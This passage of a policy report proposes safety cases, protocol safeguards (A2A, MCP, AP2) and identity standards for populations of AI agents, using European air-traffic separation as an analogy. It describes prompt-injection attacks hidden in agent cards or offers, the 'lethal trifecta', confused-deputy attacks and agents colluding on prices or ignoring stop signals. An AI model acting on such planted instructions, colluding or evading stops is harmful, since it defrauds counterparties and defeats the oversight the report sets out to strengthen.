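Measuring the errors required an independent check, because an aircraft with a faulty altimeter also reports the wrong height to controllers. *RVSM in Europe* (Parry, 2002) describes the ground stations that Eurocontrol used. Each has a central site and four receivers in a square around it. The receivers pick up an aircraft's radar transponder signal, and the station uses it to calculate the aircraft's position. After allowing for the weather, the station compares this position with the height that the aircraft reports. Eurocontrol built three stations, in Austria, Germany and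 Switzerland, and had 25 portable GPS units that could go on board aircraft that rarely flew over a station.

Eurocontrol also planned for aircraft that did not qualify. Most had to fly below 29,000 feet. Government aircraft, which made about 1% of the flights above that height, could fly there without approval, but controllers saw a warning beside them on the radar screen and kept them 2,000 feet from other traffic.

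While operators were still preparing their aircraft, FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol had received no approval plans for 40% of them, and that its council feared a shortage of approved aircraft could invalidate the safety case. Eurocontrol also fell short of its goal of monitoring aircraft that accounted for 90% of flights, but the council approved the change in July 2001. "We went for a 'go' decision with not enough aircraft having been monitored," the programme manager, Joe Sultana, told Parry. Airlines had pressed for an early start to reduce delays, although Sultana denied that the pace was too fast.

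### Where the airspace case was weakest

Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Eurocontrol largely left this system out of its risk calculation, reasoning that the system can only reduce the risk of collision, so ignoring it makes the estimate more cautious.

Ladkin (2002), in *Technical Note RVS-RR-02-03*, rejected this reasoning. Evasive manoeuvres can sometimes create a danger that was not there before, and Ladkin pointed to a chain reaction among several aircraft over Switzerland in 2000 and to the collision over Lake Constance in July 2002. To show that aircraft with the system met the target, Eurocontrol would have had to sort traffic into types of situation and add up the risks:

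overall risk = Σ (frequency of situation i) × (risk in situation i with the system switched on).

Eurocontrol staff replied that a research project had done this calculation. According to Ladkin's *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case*, the project's documents contained only simulations based on a couple of days of radar data. The hazard assessment considered encounters between two aircraft but not among three or more. Ladkin claimed only that Eurocontrol had not shown the airspace to be safe, not that it was unsafe. The objection is important for agent populations because it concerns an interaction failure, in which each aircraft's equipment can work as designed while the manoeuvres combine badly.

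Human error was the other weak point. Izquierdo estimated the vertical collision risk from all causes at 0.8 to 2 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. This was within the target of five, but more than 95% of the risk came from operational errors, such as confusion over a controller's instructions. Ground stations could not detect most of these errors, so Eurocontrol depended on reports from national authorities. A four-month campaign brought in 51 reports, 29 of them usable.

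The upper estimate was more than three times the previous year's, partly because more countries had reported, which made the airspace look more dangerous. Izquierdo judged it "tolerably safe" but warned that under-reporting made full confidence impossible. The height measurements, which did not depend on reports, were much better, and 100 of 107 classes of aircraft met the technical requirements.

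Despite these gaps, the case became a model for others. Fowler's training slides for safety engineers, *EUR RVSM* (2008), called it one of the best examples in air traffic management. ICAO's *AFI RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case* (2008) used the same three main parts for African airspace. More than two decades later, Eurocontrol's monitoring agency still tracks approvals and height-keeping, according to Eurocontrol guidelines (2024).

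### What aircraft have that agents lack

Eurocontrol dealt with a licensed fleet. A national authority had to approve an airline's aircraft for the new airspace, and controllers could see which aircraft had approval. AI agents have no comparable licence. A marketplace could create one at registration, but a hospital might later switch its agent to another model without the marketplace being able to detect the change.

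Izquierdo's calculation also assumed that altimeter errors stay stable. That stability is why measurements of one type of aircraft remain useful for years. An agent's errors can change whenever its developer updates the model or its deployer rewrites the instructions. They can even change during a negotiation, in response to a message from the other side.

A collision also has a known geometry, since it happens when two objects of known size are in the same place. Eurocontrol could therefore count near passes and work out how many would have been collisions. A marketplace operator could do something similar for overspending by counting orders that came close to a hospital's limit. A near miss is much harder to define when sellers' agents slowly raise their prices together.

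The most serious difference is that Eurocontrol could estimate how often aircraft meet and how often they err, and then multiply the two, because an altimeter's error does not depend on which aircraft is flying below. Agents adapt to one another, so the two quantities may not be separate. For example, a selling agent may make a misleading offer because it has met a buying agent that accepts such offers. Aircraft also adapt to one another when their collision-avoidance systems respond, and Ladkin attacked this part of the case. But pilots all want to avoid a collision, while some deployers profit when their agents collude.

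A marketplace could still adopt some of Eurocontrol's practices. It could measure agents' behaviour independently of their own logs and apply extra safeguards to unapproved agents, such as requiring a person to confirm their orders. It could also limit activity at first. When Britain introduced the new separation early, in April 2001, it cut traffic in some sectors by up to 20% for the first two weeks in case controllers under pressure went back to old habits.

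### When the operator writes and the regulator judges

Offshore oil and nuclear power usually divide the work differently. Kelly (2003) notes that the move from design rules to safety cases made developers and operators responsible for arguing safety. In Britain, the company that runs an offshore installation writes its safety case and may not operate the installation until the regulator has accepted the case. A nuclear site licensee also writes its own case, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses.

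This arrangement leaves responsibility with the organisation that knows the installation best and can change it. The regulator can reject the argument without having to defend any work of its own. But the arrangement assumes that one company controls the hazard, as an oil company controls its rig. The operator of a hospital marketplace has roughly that kind of control and could write a safety case for a regulator to judge. Nobody has it when agents meet across several marketplaces or on the open internet, where the situation is more like that of the airspace.

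Dividing the safety case among several holders therefore seems more workable than giving it all to one. Each marketplace operator would write the safety case for its own rules, and a regulator would judge it. The regulator or a sector body would write only the part that spans marketplaces, such as the argument that they do not all depend on one model.

### What authorities can compel in late 2026

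No authority appears to have the power to demand a population-level case. Several can demand parts of the evidence.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and require the provider to fix, restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission could ask one of them how its model behaves among other companies' agents. But these powers apply to one provider at a time, so the Commission could not use them to order several deployers to test their agents together.

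American measures are further from covering interactions. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers from 2028. An auditor might find that a developer has ignored the risk from other agents, but an audit of one company gives no access to another's agents or records. The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors at six technology companies. It too concerns how each company runs itself, and because it is voluntary, no authority can enforce it.

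The UK's critical third parties regime comes closest to addressing a population. Many banks rent computing services from the same few companies, so one failure could disrupt all of them. The Treasury can designate such a supplier for joint oversight by the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. These regulators can gather information, assess the supplier's resilience, and make and enforce rules for it (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, 2026). Designated suppliers must also run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Verdict, *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*, 2026).

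The first four critical third parties, designated in July 2026, were subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. The regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and the government expects the number of designated suppliers to stay small.

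None of the nine designated providers is mainly an AI developer. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) notes that Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations and said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows. The regulators could then ask a designated developer what would happen if a faulty update reached the agents of fifty banks on the same morning.

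That would address correlated failure, at least when the shared service breaks down. It would do less about harm that arises while the service works properly, such as when the banks' agents all sell the same asset in reaction to one another's sales. Central banks study such reactions in stress tests. The same regulators also supervise the banks, so they could in principle combine information about the shared supplier with information about the firms that use it. Few authorities in other sectors have both kinds of information.

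### Independence, responsibility and shared data

A regulator that writes a safety case judges its own work, and would find it awkward to close a marketplace it had declared safe a month earlier. Eurocontrol reduced this conflict by having one body write the case, another review it and a third make the decision. But all three belonged to an organisation that wanted more capacity, and the council went ahead although monitoring was incomplete. Ladkin, an outsider, could examine the argument because Eurocontrol had published it. Publishing the case and funding an outside critic would probably do more for independence than dividing the work between departments, although a published case for agents would have to leave out details that help attackers.

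Firms might also take less care once a regulator has made the safety case for them, and after an accident they could say they had followed its reasoning. The UK regime tries to prevent this. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) states that banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures. A population-level case could work the same way, with each firm liable for its own agent and the regulator responsible only for risks that no firm controls. This answers the objection better in law than in practice, because a small bank has little means of checking a model it shares with hundreds of others.

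Lack of expertise is an obstacle to starting soon. Eurocontrol had an experimental centre and could learn from the North Atlantic, where airlines had flown with the reduced separation since 1997. A regulator of AI agents would have no such record. It would be furthest behind developers in understanding how a model works internally, and less far behind in understanding how agents interact, since no single developer has the records of both sides either.

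Data sharing is a harder problem, particularly for a sector body. Firms do not want rivals to learn how their agents negotiate, and competition law restricts exchanges of sensitive information such as planned prices. A shared file of every supplier's pricing rules could make collusion easier, which is one of the failures the safety case is supposed to rule out. Members could instead send their data to an independent body that publishes only totals, or a regulator could collect it by legal order.

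Secrecy is only part of the problem. Many of the national authorities that reported to Eurocontrol sent too little, even though they were not commercial rivals. One of Izquierdo's remedies was a standard electronic form. The success of the ground stations suggests also collecting records automatically wherever possible, so that the safety case does not depend on firms choosing to report their own mistakes.

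A more basic objection is that AI developers are unlikely to produce highly convincing safety cases even for their own models, because they are competing to release new versions quickly and strong evidence takes time to gather. A case that a sector body assembles from weak developer modules will also be weak.

The holder can depend less on those modules if it caps order sizes, and tight caps also give developers a reason to supply evidence. Airlines had a similar incentive, because unapproved aircraft could no longer fly at the most efficient heights. By January 2001 operators had modified about 7,000 of some 10,000 aircraft, although 5,000 of these had been modified for earlier programmes over the Atlantic and Pacific. A marketplace could offer higher order limits to agents with better evidence. A large AI developer might ignore such an offer from one marketplace for hospital supplies, but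 it probably wouldn't ignore a financial regulator that set the same condition for every bank it supervises.

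## Standards for communication between agents

A marketplace can cap an agent's orders only if its software can recognise an order and tell which agent sent it. This is difficult when each firm's agents use their own message format. An agent communication protocol is a shared technical standard for how agents find and authenticate other agents or tools and exchange messages or tasks with them. Firms adopt one mainly to avoid building a separate connection to every partner, but a common format also helps an operator or regulator write rules that apply to messages from different firms' agents.

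The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools such as databases. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages open-source projects, in June 2025. Since August 2026 A2A has belonged to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

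### One order between two firms

Suppose a hospital's agent needs 500 boxes of gloves and contacts a supplier's agent that it has never dealt with. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how such an exchange begins. The hospital's agent fetches the supplier's *agent card*, a file at a fixed address on the supplier's website. The card lists who runs the agent, what it can do, where to send messages and how to authenticate. A2A has no standard registry of agents, so the hospital must already know the supplier's website or find it in a catalogue, such as the marketplace's.

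An attacker could copy the card and change only the address for messages, so that the hospital's orders go to the attacker. To prevent this, the supplier can sign its card cryptographically. The hospital's software puts the card into a standard form and checks the signature against the supplier's public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the card. The hospital must still decide whether to deal with the key's owner. A dishonest supplier could also hide instructions to the hospital's model in its own, correctly signed card.

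Next, the hospital's agent presents the kind of credentials the card specifies, although valid credentials may not reveal who is responsible for the agent. It then sends its request, with the quantity and delivery date in separate data fields if the two sides have agreed on those fields. The supplier's agent opens a task with an ID and reports the task's state, such as working, completed or rejected. It can also pause the task to ask for more information or for authorisation. The hospital's agent never sees the model, tools or plan that the supplier's agent uses.

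The supplier's agent queries a warehouse database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to find out whether 500 boxes are in stock. The database's server lists its tools and the inputs each one accepts, and the agent calls the stock-checking tool with the item and quantity. MCP's *Tools* (2026) sets the rules for this step. The server must validate the inputs and limit how often agents call its tools, and a person should be able to refuse a call. If a tool needs confirmation, for instance before reserving the last boxes, the server returns a request for input. The agent then resends the original call with the answer attached.

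The supplier's agent returns its offer and marks the task as completed. A2A does not cover payment, so that goes through a separate protocol. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, records a user's authorisation in signed documents called mandates. In its original design, a purchasing manager could sign an *intent mandate* allowing the agent to buy gloves for up to $4,000 by Friday. A *cart mandate* then fixes the exact items and price, and a *payment mandate* shows the bank or card network that an agent took part. If the hospital later disputes the purchase, the parties can compare what the agent bought with what the manager allowed.

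Each firm now holds part of the record. MCP's rules recommend that the agent's software log its tool calls. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 version began to retire MCP's own logging feature and pointed developers to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. That version also describes how to pass a trace identifier with each request, which would let someone join the records later. But Ghumare points out that developers still have to set up recording separately for each layer. The hospital can look up its task by ID, but it cannot see the supplier's warehouse queries unless the supplier shares them.

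### What a valid message can establish

| Property | What the parties can check in the glove order | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Message integrity | Nobody has changed the agent card since the supplier signed it | Whether the card describes the supplier truthfully |
| Stated sender | The request carries the hospital's credentials | Whether an intruder controls the hospital's agent |
| Declared permission | The manager signed a limit of $4,000 | Whether the purchase is sensible |
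| Common format | The quantity is a whole number in the right field | Whether the hospital needs 500 boxes |
| Common record | Both firms can store the same task ID | Whether either firm's log is complete |

Even the checks in the middle column depend on the firms using them. A2A card signatures protect only hospitals that verify them, and a May 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification made authorisation optional. MCP requests should name the software that sent them, but the sender chooses that name.

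Developers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have debated how far to trust what a server declares about itself. For example, if a server labels a tool as read-only, an agent's software may skip the confirmation step. In a March 2026 post, the MCP project stressed that such labels are only hints, because a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. Agents' software must treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or run the tool in a sealed environment.

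Labels on single tools also miss dangers that come from combining tools. The post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": an agent that can read private data, receives untrusted content and can send messages out. Someone who plants an instruction in the untrusted content can trick the agent into sending out the private data, as researchers have demonstrated with a malicious calendar entry. Agents that negotiate with other firms will usually have all three abilities. The hospital's agent knows its own price limit, reads the supplier's messages and replies to them, so a supplier could try to extract the limit by hiding an instruction in a valid offer.

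Technical proof that an agent followed a policy does not solve this problem either. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an open-source system that uses protected hardware to check each MCP tool call against a policy and sign a record of the result. An outsider can verify the record, but the record does not prove that the policy was the right one. Researchers have also extracted signing keys from such hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000.

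Communication standards are even less able to ensure stable collective behaviour, because no single message describes it. Every message can be valid while hospitals' agents all rush to one supplier or sellers' prices gradually rise together. A common format would help the marketplace operator notice such patterns, but the operator would still have to collect and analyse the messages.

### Commitments, limits and stop signals

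*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues for building safety functions into the shared systems through which agents interact. It compares these systems to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer in ways that driver training cannot.

One such function is a commitment device, which makes agents keep an agreement. Suppose 120 hospitals each need 100 boxes of gloves and the suppliers have exactly 12,000. If every agent orders 200 boxes in case of a shortage, the first 60 hospitals get twice what they need and the other 60 get none. One agent holding back alone would do little good. An assurance contract could solve this by having each agent promise to order 100 boxes if all the others do too.

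Software can enforce such a contract if every order goes through the marketplace. Enforcement is less reliable when the contract depends on events in the physical world, such as whether a delivery arrived undamaged. Chan and colleagues also warn that agents can cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Suppliers' agents could use the same kind of contract to promise one another not to cut prices, so an operator would have to restrict what agents may commit to.

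MCP already includes rate limits, but each server sets its own. If a supplier's server accepts ten orders a minute from each hospital's agent, 120 agents can send 1,200 orders a minute without breaking any limit. The supplier or the marketplace would have to limit the total. The July 2026 version of MCP makes such a limit easier to build, because each web request now includes the tool's name in its header. A gateway between the agents and the servers can use that name to count calls to an ordering tool without reading the orders.

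Chan and colleagues propose *agent channels*, which would keep agents' traffic separate from people's. If a malicious instruction started to spread from agent to agent, the marketplace could close the agent channel while hospital staff continued to order through the website. This would work only if agents used the channel. Websites could attract them with faster access, but Chan and colleagues think the opportunity may be brief, because agents are getting better at using websites designed for people.

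A2A lets the hospital's agent ask to cancel a task, but only its own and only before the task has finished. Such a request cannot stop a whole market. Breeden's June 2026 Bank of England speech, *Agents of change*, raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or halt trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A protocol could define the message for such a stop, but someone would still need the authority to send it and a way to block agents that ignored it.

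The existing protocols rely more on people who can refuse individual actions. At 6,000 negotiations a day, each of the 120 hospitals would have to approve about 50. Chan and colleagues note that people may ignore warnings that come too often, and Breeden thinks it is unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does. Human approval is more useful for rare actions, such as orders above a set value.

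### Reporting and undoing mistakes

A firm often cannot see the damage that its agent does elsewhere. If a hospital's agent passes a malicious instruction to a supplier's agent, the supplier may be the first to notice. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that agents report incidents involving other agents. Whoever receives the reports would need to filter out false ones, since a supplier could have its agents file complaints about a rival. Ghumare's list of A2A operations includes no standard way to report an incident.

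They also include no way to reverse a finished task. Chan and colleagues propose *rollbacks*, which would void or undo an agent's actions. This is relatively simple for a database entry but much harder for an order that other agents have already acted on. A cooling-off period would help, but it would slow deliveries.

Even avoiding duplicate orders takes extra work. Suppose the supplier's server records the order for 500 boxes, but the connection fails before the agent receives confirmation. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, the agent must send the request again with a new request number. Unless the server recognises the repeat, the hospital could receive 1,000 boxes. Programmers call an operation *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. MCP does not directly enforce this property, according to 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency cited by TinyFish, a web-automation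 company. The server's developer can enforce it by giving each order a number that stays the same when the agent retries.

These functions differ in how many firms must adopt them before they help. Chan and colleagues observe that tools for human oversight and rollback are useful even to a single firm, but a communication protocol works only if both sides use it. A market-wide limit or stop signal needs even wider adoption, because agents that do not take part can keep trading.

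### Who is writing the standards

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. ExecutiveGov reported three priorities: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies; open-source protocols; and research on agent security and identity. None is specifically about how large numbers of agents behave together. The initiative opened with two consultations, one on security threats and safeguards until 9 March and one on agents' identity and authorisation until 2 April, and NIST also promised research and guidance. NIST cannot compel firms to adopt a standard, although government buyers often write its standards into contracts.

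MCP's specification requires servers to control access and limit the rate of calls. But MCP's developers cannot make a server's owner follow these rules, and a server that ignores them can still exchange valid messages. One draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) analyses weaknesses in MCP, but it goes too far in asserting that the specification contains no binding security requirements. The IETF develops many of the internet's basic standards, and anyone can submit a draft to it.

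Companies that use the protocols do most of the detailed work on standards. By March 2026, developers had submitted five proposals for new MCP labels. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of these, on trust and sensitive data, after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products, so firms do want some safety functions. The proposals mostly help one user's software decide whether to allow an action, which is useful for security but does little about herding or collusion.

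Standards for collective behaviour may also be premature. The latest Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Some are well established and already have tools that work across companies, but researchers are still working out practices for multi-agent systems. A standards body could define a stop signal now, but it could not yet specify a test to show that a market of agents will remain stable.

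### Wide adoption and weak servers

MCP spread without any legal mandate. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. The Model Context Protocol project reported close to half a billion. These figures overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same software each time they rebuild a program. They also reflect connections between agents and tools, not between agents. More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to Ghumare, but an organisation can support a protocol without using it much. Reid and colleagues found that firms in Australia still rarely set out to connect their agents to those of other firms.

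Safety features have spread less evenly. In March 2026, no MCP software let users filter tools by their safety labels. The nearest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on. Developers of highly autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as an obstacle, while large companies want more labels than MCP provides.

Scans by security firms show that many developers adopt a protocol without its protections. Forkast, a news site, reports that Trend Micro found 492 MCP servers on the open internet with neither authentication nor encryption, which left 1,402 tools open to anyone. BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 servers and judged 36.7% potentially vulnerable to an attack in which an outsider tricks a server into sending requests for them. Both companies sell security products, and BlueRock's figure counts potential vulnerabilities, not successful attacks.

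In the July 2026 version, each request stands alone, whereas servers previously had to remember a session with each agent. This makes large services easier to run. Akamai, a network and security company, concludes that the change prevents attackers from hijacking protocol sessions but leaves developers to build important security boundaries themselves. SecurityWeek describes another risk, in which an attacker sends one request that takes little computing to start a long task that takes much more, then disconnects while the server keeps working. A fault in one firm's agent could overload a supplier in the same way without any attacker.

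### One standard or several

Breeden worries that AI firms and payment systems will each develop their own protocols, which would lead to fragmentation and "walled gardens", closed networks whose agents deal only with one another. Hospitals might then have to use a particular company's agent to reach certain suppliers. A regulator combining records from several marketplaces would also have to convert them from different formats.

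Some of the protocols have merged. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol became part of A2A in August 2025, and A2A and MCP are now hosted by the same foundation. But incompatible versions of a single protocol can also divide a network. When A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, software written for the previous version could no longer read its messages without a compatibility mode. The official JavaScript kit didn't support version 1.0 until four months later.

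A single standard has drawbacks too, because it lets more pairs of agents affect one another. If 200 agents are split into four closed networks of 50, 4,900 pairs can communicate, compared with 19,900 if all the agents can reach one another. Open access should bring hospitals more competition and lower prices, but it also creates about four times as many routes for a malicious instruction to pass between agents.

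Shared software can also cause correlated failure. An error in MCP's official Python kit could affect every agent and server that uses it, even if they run on different models. The maintainers can fix the error once for everyone, but each firm remains exposed until it updates. MCP keeps retired features working for at least twelve months, which makes upgrades easier but can also keep weak features in use. Several independent implementations of one standard would lower the risk of a shared programming error, but not of a flaw in the standard itself.

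Firms' incentives make them much more likely to adopt some safety functions than others. A hospital gains directly from access controls and protection against duplicate orders. It gains less from reporting its own agent's mistakes, and may lose money when a stop signal halts its trades to protect other hospitals. Chan and colleagues doubt that the market will provide even human oversight tools to the extent society needs, because some controls could reduce AI companies' revenue.

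An operator could require the less popular functions without waiting for the industry to agree. Both protocols allow extensions, so a hospital marketplace could define a standard stop message, incident report and order number, and admit only agents that support them. It would also have to test whether agents stop when they receive the message, and block those that don't. Several marketplaces could adopt the same extension, perhaps at a regulator's insistence, so that suppliers build it only once. On the open internet, no operator can refuse entry, so the agents most likely to ignore a stop message can leave the extension out.

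## Verifiable identities for agents

Before a marketplace can block an agent that ignores stop messages, it has to tell that agent apart from the other 199 and recognise it if it returns. An agent ID is a verifiable identifier for an agent, or for one running copy of it, with information such as who is responsible for it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compare such IDs to an aircraft's tail number, which inspectors can use to find that aircraft's maintenance and incident records. They note that the law may require a company to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. This disclosure may not tell people which system it is or whom to contact when it malfunctions.

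### What an ID would contain

In their design, an ID consists of a unique string that refers to the agent, called the identifier, and a set of attributes, which the ID either contains or links to. Suppose a purchasing company runs a buying agent on behalf of one of the 120 hospitals. The agent's ID might include these attributes:

| Attribute | Example | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | The session that opened at 9:14 this morning | The purchasing company |
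| Model | The developer's name and the version number | The model's developer |
| Deployer | The purchasing company | A company register |
| Party represented | The hospital | The hospital |
| Permissions | Gloves for up to $4,000, by Friday | The hospital's purchasing manager |
| Certifications | Passed the marketplace's entry test in June | The tester |
| Incident history | Two duplicate orders this year | The marketplace, or the suppliers affected |

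No single party can confirm every entry in an agent's ID, so a useful ID would be a collection of statements signed by different organisations. Some entries are also sensitive. Chan and colleagues give the example of the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions. It may contain a *jailbreak* (text designed to get around the model's safeguards), which a supplier would want to know about, but it may also contain the user's private information. They therefore suggest showing different entries to different readers, so that, for instance, only government authorities can see who the user is.

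### What counts as one agent

Chan and colleagues attach the ID to an *instance*, which is roughly one chat session with one user. They chose this small unit because two sessions on the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. Under their definition, even regenerating a chatbot's answer creates a new instance. They acknowledge that this simple definition ignores memory, which an agent may carry between sessions.

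If both agents open a new session for each of the 6,000 daily negotiations, the marketplace's 200 agents would create 12,000 new instances a day. Most instances would have no incident history, because they exist for only a few minutes. Chan and colleagues therefore also let attributes describe larger groups, such as all incidents involving one user, or all incidents between hospitals and one version of a model.

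Agents also start other agents. In one case from *IDs for AI Systems*, a user tells an instance to run a personalised influence campaign, and it creates many more instances, each targeting one person. An investigator who found one of these would struggle to find the rest. If whoever runs the instances records a link from each new instance's ID to the original, the investigator can connect them all to one user.

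When a deployer changes its agent's model, the ID may stay valid even though the agent now behaves differently. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, calls a similar risk "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities evolve while its level of authorisation stays the same. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, a Kantara group planned to extend its list of identity risks to agents but wrote a separate one instead, partly because people can copy agents at scale and some agents exist for only seconds.

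The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts about it, such as the cryptographic signature of its current code and model. Software would check both the identity and the facts whenever the agent did something critical. An agent with a new model would fail the check until it received a new identity.

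This works best for a firm that runs its own models. A hospital that rents a model over the internet cannot inspect it and can only pass on what the developer says about the version. Frequent new identities would also erase an agent's record unless each one linked to its predecessor, and a deployer with a bad record would want to drop the link. A marketplace would therefore probably need three linked identifiers: one for the responsible firm, which lasts for years, one for each version of the agent, and one for each session.

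### From issue to revocation

Firms already have standards for much of this because ordinary programs also need credentials. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* names many of them. The order for 500 boxes of gloves shows where each standard applies.

The agent first needs an identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for identifying running software. A server checks which program is asking and which machine it is running on, then issues a short-lived signed document containing the program's name.

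The agent also needs permission, which it can get through OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give an app access to an account without handing over their password. The purchasing manager approves the agent's access, and a server issues a token that the agent can show to the marketplace. Traditional tokens grant broad permissions, such as placing orders of any kind. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can limit the agent to ordering gloves worth up to $4,000.

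The agent sends the token with its order. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. With another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), the agent also signs each request with a secret key, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it.

The marketplace then checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, and that the server issued it for this marketplace. It can use AuthZEN, a standard format, to ask a separate policy service whether this agent may place this order.

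Chan and colleagues name four conditions for relying on an ID: nobody has altered it, its stated author created it, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the reader trusts the author. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures establish authorship. An attacker could still attach a genuine ID to a different agent, so the issuer has to tie the ID to the agent's own messages. Cryptography cannot establish whether the author deserves trust. Chan and colleagues consider the four conditions insufficient even when all of them are met.

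Suppose the buying agent starts three sub-agents, one for each supplier to approach. If they share its token, the marketplace's records will show one agent where there are four. It is better for each sub-agent to get its own token, which names both the sub-agent and the agent it works for and grants narrower permissions. OAuth has an extension for exchanging one token for another in this way. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry the original authorisation along the chain and help ensure that it narrows with each delegation.

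Shrinking each agent's permissions does not protect a budget, however. If the buying agent has a limit L of $4,000 and gives each sub-agent a limit of $4,000 too, no sub-agent has more authority than its parent, yet together they can spend $12,000. The sub-agents' limits have to satisfy

L₁ + L₂ + L₃ ≤ L,

or all three have to draw on one running total.

To end the agent's access, the hospital can cancel its credentials or let them expire. If the marketplace checks only the expiry date, a thief can use a stolen one-hour token for at most an hour, but a stolen 90-day key for up to 90 days. Cancelling a token early requires informing every service that might accept it and cancelling the sub-agents' tokens too. Kantara's list of risks includes identities that remain after a firm has retired the agent, and dormant credentials that attackers can exploit. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management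 helps firms remove an account from several systems at once. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* lists it among the standards NIST is considering for agents.

### NIST's ten tenets

Most of these standards predate today's AI agents, and in February 2026 NIST began asking how well they fit. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the concept paper for its consultation on identity, NIST asked how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, how an agent should act on someone's behalf, how to tie an agent's identity to a person's, and whether an agent's identity should persist or last only for one task.

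Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said the paper drew around 650 responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Respondents disagreed about whether standards should evolve from existing ones or break with them, but Galluzzo said more favoured evolution.

Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published NIST's answer on 27 October, together with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what the ten tenets require:

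- Each agent has its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and an investigator can trace it to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent is allowed to do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A log that the agent cannot alter records its actions and reveals any tampering.

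Separating permission from decision limits the damage that hidden instructions can do. In a *confused deputy* attack, an outsider without access gets an agent with access to act for them. For example, a supplier could hide instructions in an offer to make the hospital's agent look up a rival's prices. The attack can succeed if the model decides which files it may open. Under the tenets, ordinary software would apply fixed rules to each request, so a deceived agent could misuse only the permissions it already had. Those permissions must therefore also be narrow, and NIST intends the tenets to work together.

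NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Galluzzo said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of work. NIST plans demonstrations for business and consumer uses, followed by a practice guide with worked examples. The requirements concern individual agents, not how agents affect one another.

NIST's recent texts use "SI" where earlier ones used "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The NIST project behind the tenets is therefore now called *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Only the wording has changed, and "SI" in the tenets does not mean a new, more powerful kind of agent.

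### Inside a firm, between firms or on a public register

The standards are most mature for use within a single firm, which both issues and checks every credential. The Coalition for Secure AI's proposal and most of NIST's August post address this setting. Practice lags behind the standards even here, and NIST describes employees who share their passwords with agents or let agents run under their user accounts. The firm's records may then attribute an agent's order to an employee, and the agent can do whatever the employee can.

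Credentials work between firms only if both sides trust the issuer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, describes several measures, including *identity binding*, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent. For instance, an agent's phone calls could include the identity of whoever controls it, which would make scams easier to punish. Binding could also provide evidence that an agent made a contract on a company's behalf. It would not settle who is liable, since the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and their employer might all share responsibility.

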